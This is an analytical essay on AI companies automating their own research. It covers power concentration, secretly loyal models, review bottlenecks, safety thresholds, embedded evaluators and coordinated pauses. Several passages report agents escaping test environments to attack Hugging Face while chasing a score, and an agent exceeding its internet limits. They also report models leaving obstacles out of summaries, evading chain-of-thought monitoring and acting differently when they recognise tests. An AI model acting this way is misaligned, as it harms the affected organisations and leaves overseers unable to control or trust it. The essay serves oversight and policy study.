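The evidence supports a smaller claim. The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer overstates the gain in productivity, and Anthropic's research staff estimate that they get about four times as much done. If that were true of everyone, 100 people would do the work of 400. Both figures come from technical staff, who do the kind of work agents are best at, and leave out people such as lawyers and sales staff.

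By Amdahl's law, 100 people could do the work of 1,000 only if agents took over 90% of the work and did it almost instantly. The share rises to 99% for the work of 10,000 people and 99.9% for the work of 100,000. At those higher shares, people would do almost nothing except choose goals, and no company works that way. The leading AI companies have also been adding staff quickly while their agents improved.

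Some large projects would still need people for physical work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Both have relied on physical labour for much of their work. Software agents could replace the planners, but a small group would still need robots or other people to build the factories and move the parcels.

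### Fewer witnesses

AI research is mostly done on computers, so AI companies could replace their human staff earlier than armies or warehouses could. At present, a team works on each major model, and anyone who wanted to give the model a hidden loyalty would have to deceive or recruit the team. If AI agents did the work, that person might not have to deceive or recruit anyone.

Control could pass to a small group without anyone intending it. AI agents are cheaper than researchers for many tasks, and people slow the process down when they insist on reading everything. A company could keep its researchers on the payroll but stop showing them most of the work. Boards, regulators and journalists would then learn less, because they often depend on employees to tell them when an official account is wrong. A small group is also easier to bribe or threaten than a large one, and has fewer people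 who might notice a foolish decision.

Employees have power as well as information. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back. The threat worked because OpenAI was worth little without its staff. An owner whose AI agents could do the research could have ignored it. Employee power doesn't necessarily make a company safer, since in this case it protected a chief executive from the board that was supposed to supervise him.

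Automation might also make misconduct easier to detect. AI agents could read every change to a model, which no human team has time to do, and report anything suspicious to an outside body. But the people being monitored would usually choose the agents' instructions, so the agents would be a much better check if they reported to an independent auditor rather than to the chief executive.

### Three routes to concentrated power

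*Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile by Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent sources.

**Power grabs** include the coups above and cases where a leader has such an advantage in AI that nobody can resist. Elected leaders could also take power more slowly, by using legal powers that governments often have but rarely use because they don't have enough staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every tax return its critics had ever filed, and each investigation might be lawful.

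**Economic forces.** Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because workers pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Countries that rely on oil revenue often have less accountable governments, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI revenue to have a similar effect. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change.

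A company could also outgrow everyone else. If it produced 1% of the world's output and doubled in size every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would produce half of everything after seven years and 99% after fourteen. But no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income today, and this one would have to keep buying land, energy and minerals from people who could see what was happening. Governments could also tax it. Such a large difference in growth would probably not last.

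A small group could interfere with what other people know. People who are losing power have to notice it before they can act together, but AI companies may work in secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI systems may also give advice that favours the companies that made them. For example, a legislator might ask an assistant whether two AI companies should be allowed to merge, when one of those companies built the assistant. The answer could favour that company by accident, because of how the company trained the assistant.

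Hadshar calls this the least studied of the three and says the experts consulted disagree about which matters most. She worries mainly about the three combining. Wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to get richer, and people won't put up much resistance to either if they can't tell what is going on.

The second route seems to need the most extraordinary assumptions, and the slow kind of power grab the fewest. An elected leader already has an army, a police force and a legal claim to obedience, and only has to replace officials who might object. A company trying to overthrow a strong state would start without any of these.

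### How large a lead would matter?

All three routes are easier for somebody with much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to fall, partly because the cost of developing a frontier model has been growing 2.5 times a year. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling by two-thirds a year. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, then at these rates a new frontier model would cost about $6 billion two years later, while matching the old one would cost about $110 million. So fewer organisations can stay at the frontier, but many can afford abilities that were once rare.

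A lead therefore matters most if it is long or if progress is very fast. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once machines do all AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. At that speed, a rival four months behind would be using AI that was three years out of date by today's standards, and a rival one month behind would be using AI that was nine months out of date.

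This estimate depends on the returns to research, which are too uncertain for anyone to know whether progress would speed up by itself. The lead would also be hard to keep. If the rival automated its research too, it would reach each level of capability four months after the leader, however large the gap between them looked at any moment. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those four months to gain a lasting advantage, such as by buying up chips, persuading the government to restrict competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

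Hacking is the most worrying thing a leader could do in four months, because it needs no factories. If armed forces relied on autonomous weapons that shared the same software, an attacker who found one flaw might be able to disable or take over many of them at once. An army of drones would take longer because the factories must be built first. Davidson and colleagues think that AI could make it possible to raise such an army quickly and in secret, but this seems the weakest of their scenarios. It depends on robots already being able to do nearly all factory work, and on nobody noticing the deliveries or the electricity use.

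For now, rivals limit a leader's power because leads are short. Several companies have models of similar ability, and open-weight models have recently trailed by only a few months. But equally good models don't give their owners equal power, because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets one capable assistant, while the largest companies can run enough copies to make up an enormous workforce.

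The government is probably the strongest limit on a company, because data centres are large buildings that need the electricity grid, imported chips and the government's permission to operate. But if a government merged its country's AI companies into one secret project, the project's lead could last for years and would belong to people who already commanded an army. The most worrying lead may therefore be one that a government creates deliberately, perhaps for safety reasons.

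### Would fewer developers be safer?

People who favour fewer developers have serious reasons. An AI system that helps scientists make vaccines may also help someone make a biological weapon, and the more people have it, the more likely one of them is to try. Competition also gives companies a reason to skimp on safety tests, and a single developer would have no competitors. Davidson and colleagues accept that one central project could spend more on safety and protect its models better against theft. 80,000 Hours adds that if one country held all the power, there would be no more wars between great powers.

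Hadshar replies that there are other ways to reduce these risks, including regulation and international agreements, and that many remedies for concentration reduce them too. For example, inspecting models for hidden loyalties may also reveal goals that nobody meant to give them. She warns that the race to become the only developer could be very dangerous, since anyone who expected to lose would have a reason to take risks. This is a strong objection to a plan to let one company win, but a weaker one to a plan that all the main governments had agreed to.

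Konwinski argues for openness by comparing AI with the internet. Telecom companies would have liked to own the network, but a few people kept its basic rules open, so other businesses could build on them without asking permission. The comparison is more helpful for understanding innovation than danger, because nobody could cause a disaster by reading the rules for sending data. Open rules also didn't stop a handful of companies from later dominating search and social media.

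The dispute gets easier if access is considered one ability at a time. Davidson and colleagues strongly oppose letting any one group have sole access to a dangerous ability, but they don't want to publish everything either:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who protect important systems, then others |
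| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | Nearly everyone, unless a particular use is harmful |

In hacking, it matters who gets a capable model first. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Anthropic says the hard part is now repairing them quickly enough. If everyone had received the model at the same time, attackers could have used the flaws before anybody fixed them. But whoever learns of the flaws first could also use them to attack, so Davidson and colleagues want several parties to watch the people doing the repairs.

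### What could prevent it

A leader determined to seize power might be able to remove many safeguards. Davidson and colleagues still think safeguards would help, because many people would take power only if it were easy. Removing some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, also requires more than one party's consent. 80,000 Hours warns that reducing the danger from one group can increase the danger from another. If officials supervise AI companies more closely, for example, company leaders will find it harder to seize power, but officials may find it easier.

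OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic rewrote its version, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic explains there that soldiers and officials who refuse to give such help have historically been a check on tyranny. Davidson and colleagues asked for almost exactly this rule. But Anthropic wrote the rule and can change it, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document.

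No general law requires companies to publish these instructions. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to describe a model's intended behaviour to the regulator. Publishing the instructions mainly helps against open loyalties, because a company would leave a hidden loyalty out of them.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has intentionally trained to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing it. A simple version might do one fixed thing when it sees a certain phrase. A sophisticated one would judge for itself when and how to help that person or group.

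*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train basic secret loyalties into open-weight models. These models can pass an inspection if the auditor only asks them questions and reads the answers. The paper also mentions a leading model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This seems to be Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users saw it searching for Musk's opinions. Nobody has shown that xAI intended this, so it may not count as a secret loyalty. Users also noticed within days, because the model displayed its searches.

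Inspectors do better when they have more access to a model. In a 2025 experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. The experiment was small, and the hidden objective was not loyalty to anyone, though Davidson and colleagues think the same method is even better suited to finding hidden loyalties. A company with much better AI than its auditors have might also hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid their objective.

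Companies can also make tampering harder by giving different teams control of different stages of training. They can store a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from its parameters, so that anyone can later check whether the parameters have changed. A fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty already present when the company took it. All these methods are either still being researched or voluntary, and *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* says that very few people work on the problem. Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the EU's code specifically requires an inspection for hidden loyalties.

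Whistleblower protection has the firmest legal basis of these remedies. Since January 2026, the California law has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers, and it requires the largest developers to let employees report those dangers anonymously within the company. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

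The California law protects employees whose job is to deal with safety incidents, and it defines catastrophic risk mostly in terms of deaths and damage. An engineer who discovered that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might therefore not qualify on either count. More fundamentally, the law can only protect people who are there to notice a problem. It would be much more useful if companies also had to keep enough people involved in training to understand what was happening.

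OpenAI and Anthropic share restricted AI abilities with outside defenders, but the companies mostly choose who receives them, sometimes with the American government. Davidson and colleagues would also give access to auditors, legislators from every major party and allied governments. They want armed forces to buy AI from several independent companies, so that a hidden loyalty or software flaw in one company's AI could not affect every system. The American Defense Department's 2025 contracts with four AI companies fit this advice, though several contractors could still build their products on the same company's model.

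Shared access seems the most useful of these remedies against a leader with exclusive abilities, because it gives other people the means to detect and resist abuse. But the abilities that are most important to share are also the most tightly restricted.

A lead of a few months in AI would be over long before a competition case like the one against Google ended. The American government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly and decided on remedies in September 2025. American law also allows a monopoly that a company wins without anticompetitive behaviour, so a company that just had the best AI might not break any rule. Competition law is better suited to earlier steps, such as stopping AI companies from merging or from buying the firms that supply their rivals with chips.

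**Open models.** Open-weight models are widely available in late 2026. Once they catch up with a closed model, its owner can no longer deny everyone else its abilities. Outsiders can also examine an open model's parameters directly, which they can't do with a closed model. But developers seldom publish all the training data, and that data helped the teams find the hidden objective in the 2025 experiment. The main argument against releasing an open model with abilities such as designing biological weapons is that nobody can withdraw it afterward.

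**Public and international projects.** The United States began a pilot scheme in 2024 to give researchers access to computing power, and California's law sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster. Both are far smaller than what the leading companies have, and no public or international project is known to have trained a frontier model. A research commons like Konwinski's would help outsiders understand the technology without giving any one person control of it. A single national project would give one person that control unless its founders divided authority over it, so Davidson and colleagues advise against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds one anyway, they want courts, legislators and preferably allies to oversee it.

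One precedent for giving allies a say is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States, Britain and Canada jointly managed the development of the atomic bomb. The United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima. But the agreement was secret, even from most of the American Congress, and the United States soon needed British help much less. Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

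## Can people control a technology they no longer develop?

In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people could lose control of a machine simply because it works faster than they do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, he compared people to a driver who can't stop the car before it hits a wall. He concluded that if nobody can intervene in time, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

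One of Wiener's examples was a draughts program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, which learned from practice until it could beat him. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and can only carry out its programmer's intentions. But Wiener's warning applies even if machines have no will, because a programmer can give slightly wrong instructions, and a fast machine may finish carrying them out before he notices the mistake.

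### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when many of them got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. This is close to what Wiener described, since the agents had been given a score to raise and nobody had given them a hostile purpose.

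The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic took longer to find a similar problem. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported.

These were mostly tests of hacking, in which developers want the model to attack something, so they are weak evidence about how models behave in ordinary work. They are better evidence about containment, because both companies believed the tests could not affect anyone outside and later found out they were wrong.

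Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release while it secured its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got past the limits on its internet access during a training run, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

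In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. A court may not agree.

The pauses show that people can still stop AI development when they notice something wrong. Problems may be harder to notice as machines do more of the development.

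### Review becomes the slowest step

Suppose engineers spend a tenth of their time reading one another's code. If AI agents let each of them produce eight times as much code, as they have at Anthropic, reading all of it with the same care would take eight-tenths of their time. If output rose more than tenfold, they would not have time to read it all. The company could produce code only as fast as people can read it, check only a sample, or have machines check it. A company that slows down can fall behind competitors that don't, so companies will probably combine sampling and machine checks.

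METR's investigators had this problem when they studied the Hugging Face attack. The team of three had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team at least knew what had happened and was looking for the cause, whereas someone reviewing a new model has to look for problems without knowing whether there are any.

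A reviewer who can't read everything depends on summaries, which the system under review often writes. The GPT-6.2 models have a greater tendency to leave out known obstacles, and a reader of such a summary would think an experiment had gone to plan when the agent had worked around a fault.

Developers have two ways to check a model's account of its work, and both are getting less reliable. One is to read its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests, according to a passage thezvi quotes. The other is to test the model in a situation where it might misbehave. But a model that recognises the test may behave differently, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

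OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models that often thought about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, since one might expect models to behave better when they know somebody is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore seem useful for comparing models, but less useful for predicting how often a particular model will misbehave.

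### How a small error rate adds up

OpenAI describes two ways a model that is good at AI research could cause severe harm. It could run without authorisation, for instance by obtaining passwords or copies of model parameters. It could also corrupt the research that later decisions depend on, by altering a test, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The corrupted work might look ordinary and do no immediate damage, but if nobody caught it, it could weaken the safety measures for future models.

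A simple calculation shows why this matters more when models follow one another quickly. Let p be the chance that making a new model introduces a serious flaw, c the share of such flaws that checks catch, and n the number of generations. The chance that at least one flaw gets through is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − c))<sup>n</sup>

The table assumes that p is 5%. Nobody has measured p or c for real models, so the figures only illustrate the pattern.

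| Share of flaws that checks catch | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25% | 2% | 12% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| One third | 3.3% | 29% | 82% |

If checks catch 80% of serious flaws and leave only 1 model in 100 with an undetected one, the chance that at least one such model gets through over 50 generations is still about 40%. Fifty generations would take 25 years with a new model every six months, which leaves plenty of time to improve the checks, but only about four years with a new model every month.

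Developers would also get more chances to find a flaw they had missed. If each generation's checks had an independent 80% chance of catching it, it would survive three more rounds less than 1% of the time. But the checks may have missed the flaw because they can't detect flaws of that kind, in which case the same checks will miss it every time. For example, a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

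Flaws could also multiply, since a flawed model helps to make the next one. Suppose each flaw produces two similar flaws in the next model. If checks catch two-thirds of the new flaws, an average of 0.67 remain for each flaw in the previous model, and flaws gradually die out. If checks catch only a third, 1.33 remain, and after ten generations there are almost 18 flaws for every one at the start. In this example, the number of flaws falls if checks catch more than half of them.

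Whether control lasts therefore depends on whether the checks improve as fast as the models do. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap:

G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>

C<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and C<sub>control</sub> for the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed measure. A growing gap between the two doesn't prove that people have lost control, because the safeguards may have started with a wide margin, and a constant gap may already be too large.

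### Why machines might make control easier

Better AI could also improve the checks. Anthropic says models might become capable and aligned enough to find alignment solutions that people have not found, or wise enough to halt development if they can't. But it also says that rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, and that people might not be able to tell which was happening.

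The most concrete evidence for optimism is a test in which Anthropic's automated code reviewer found about a third of the bugs that the company's engineers had missed and that had caused past incidents. If human reviewers caught 80% of bugs and the automated reviewer then caught a third of the rest, together they would catch about 87%. Machines and people evidently miss different things, so a check that uses both is stronger than either alone.

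However, people wrote the code in that test. When a model writes code and another copy of it reviews the code, both copies may miss the same errors. All the bugs in the test had also caused incidents that somebody noticed. A model that subtly distorts its successor's training data might cause no incident for years, so nobody would have past cases to test a reviewer on.

Alignment research has a similar difficulty. Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a strong one, but people had given them a score to raise. AI agents should help a lot with the parts of alignment that researchers can score this way, but less with deciding whether the score measures what people care about, which was Wiener's worry.

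### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies publish rules about what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's highest level is called Critical. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

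OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model High in self-improvement if it is equivalent to a strong research assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate the research. A High model requires tight security. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. These rules also cover models that only OpenAI's staff use. But OpenAI decides when a model has crossed a threshold, and it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI also described GPT-6.2 Astra only as the first High model it had released, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that rating earlier.

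Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it relaxed this rule so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI itself caused most of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's own experiments have found that programmers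 overestimate how much AI helps them.

Human researchers still directed the work, mostly using AI as an assistant. But Anthropic had not released three of the models behind the acceleration, which had finished training between July and October, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered the models that mattered most.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied to METR's findings by promising a report within weeks on where the company stood. The disagreement shows that this kind of rule is weak, because a company can be the last to agree that it has crossed its own threshold.

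### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model might sabotage its successor or run without authorisation inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

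Anthropic therefore gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools in October, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, including by undermining the alignment of their successors.
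- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training.

These arrangements apply more directly than any other response to AI that a company uses before release, but it is unclear how much the evaluators can see. In September Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to. If anyone else contacts the team, it must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that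 no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The rules on publishing matter as much as access. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals limit its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz calls the evaluators credible and the investigations valuable, but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

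METR's study of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of such access. Over about 11 weeks, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff, and it published a conclusion that outsiders could not have reached. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so make the risk worse. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it in confidence to a regulator.

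### The accord and the laws

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to press reports. OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. An auditor of internal controls could look at unreleased models, so the accord might affect how companies that take it seriously use those models internally.

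The European Union's AI Act is binding, but mostly covers models that companies put on the market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will take more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which may be well before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may never reach it. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice, however, agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

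California's law, in force since January 2026, more clearly covers companies' internal use of their own models. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for companies that spend billions on compute.

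The law mainly requires disclosure, so a company that accurately described a weak plan might comply. Developers must report certain safety incidents within 15 days, but most of the categories involve death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test and physically harmed no one, might not need to be reported.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on the Californian approach and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither state gives a regulator the power to decide whether a company should let AI build its own successors, so for now the companies decide. OpenAI wrote in September that any decision to go ahead should rest on keeping people in control and on "informed democratic choices", according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit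 Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press for the same article that pursuing autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

### Slowing down together

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies accept outside evaluators, then coordinate how fast they improve their models, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to accepting evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed. Pacing would affect companies' internal AI only if they agreed to slow their research as well as their releases.

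Anthropic had already explained in June what it would need before slowing down. Several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

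Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic mentions the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors spent years at the gates of each other's missile plants. Inspectors could find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but they would also need to know what the chips were calculating. AI research consists largely of small experiments that look much like ordinary customer work from outside. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on AI improving AI.

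Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would change who leads without creating the wider discussion that is missing. Suppose a company is three months ahead. A two-week pause would leave it ahead, but a six-month pause would put it three months behind, and the new leader might be less careful.

The first reply is that the length of a pause matters. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Short pauses to fix a particular problem seem practical, so the argument doesn't justify refusing to make them. It is a much stronger argument against long pauses to let alignment research catch up.

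Every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them stops. The argument therefore describes the problem but does not justify continuing. Anthropic partly agrees, since it concludes that the world needs a way to verify a joint pause.

A leader's pause might also slow its competitors. McCandlish removed evidence from METR's report because it could help other developers go faster. If he is right that they learn from the leader's methods, they would have less to learn once the leader stopped inventing new ones. They would still catch up, but perhaps more slowly than in the simple calculation.

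A pause that a few people begin can also spread. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers generally complied, although no law required it. An international meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety principles the following February, and in 1976 the American government issued guidelines for the research it funded. But relatively few laboratories could do these experiments, scientists could specify precisely which ones were risky, and almost nobody was making money from them yet. Anthropic, by contrast, was preparing for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever when METR reported how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

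## What happens when few people understand what everyone depends on?

If companies agreed to stop developing new AI systems, people would still have to run and repair the ones they already relied on. E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a society that can no longer do this. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. Its engineers know their own parts well but understand less and less of their neighbours' work, until there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When faults appear, people complain for a while and then get used to them. Eventually the apparatus that does the repairs needs repair itself, and the society dies with the Machine.

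A real society could move in this direction if skilled people got out of practice, their know-how disappeared when they retired, or nobody trained their successors. There is some evidence about each.

### Left with the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge writes about people who run chemical plants and similar processes. She points out that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

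Control skills get worse without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may run it like a beginner. But she takes over only when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, and nobody has that long in an emergency.

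Watching is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. An automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it. And an operator can't properly check a computer's decisions if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than she does.

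In 1983 most people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that these plants depended on skills later generations of operators would not have.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits this description. At night over the Atlantic, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude. They put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. Poor communication in the cockpit and confusing warnings also contributed, so lack of practice doesn't fully explain the crash.

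Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and industrial experience, so the paper can't show how fast skills fade. The argument also applies better to some jobs than others. An engineer at an AI company who steps in when an agent gets stuck also gets only the hard cases, but the agent can usually wait while she works out what happened.

### Do people get worse when AI helps them?

The most direct tests come from colonoscopies. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

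Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

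This design can't show that AI caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, and although the researchers adjusted for this, the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Still, a loss of attention is plausible. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software marked it for them.

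A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases.

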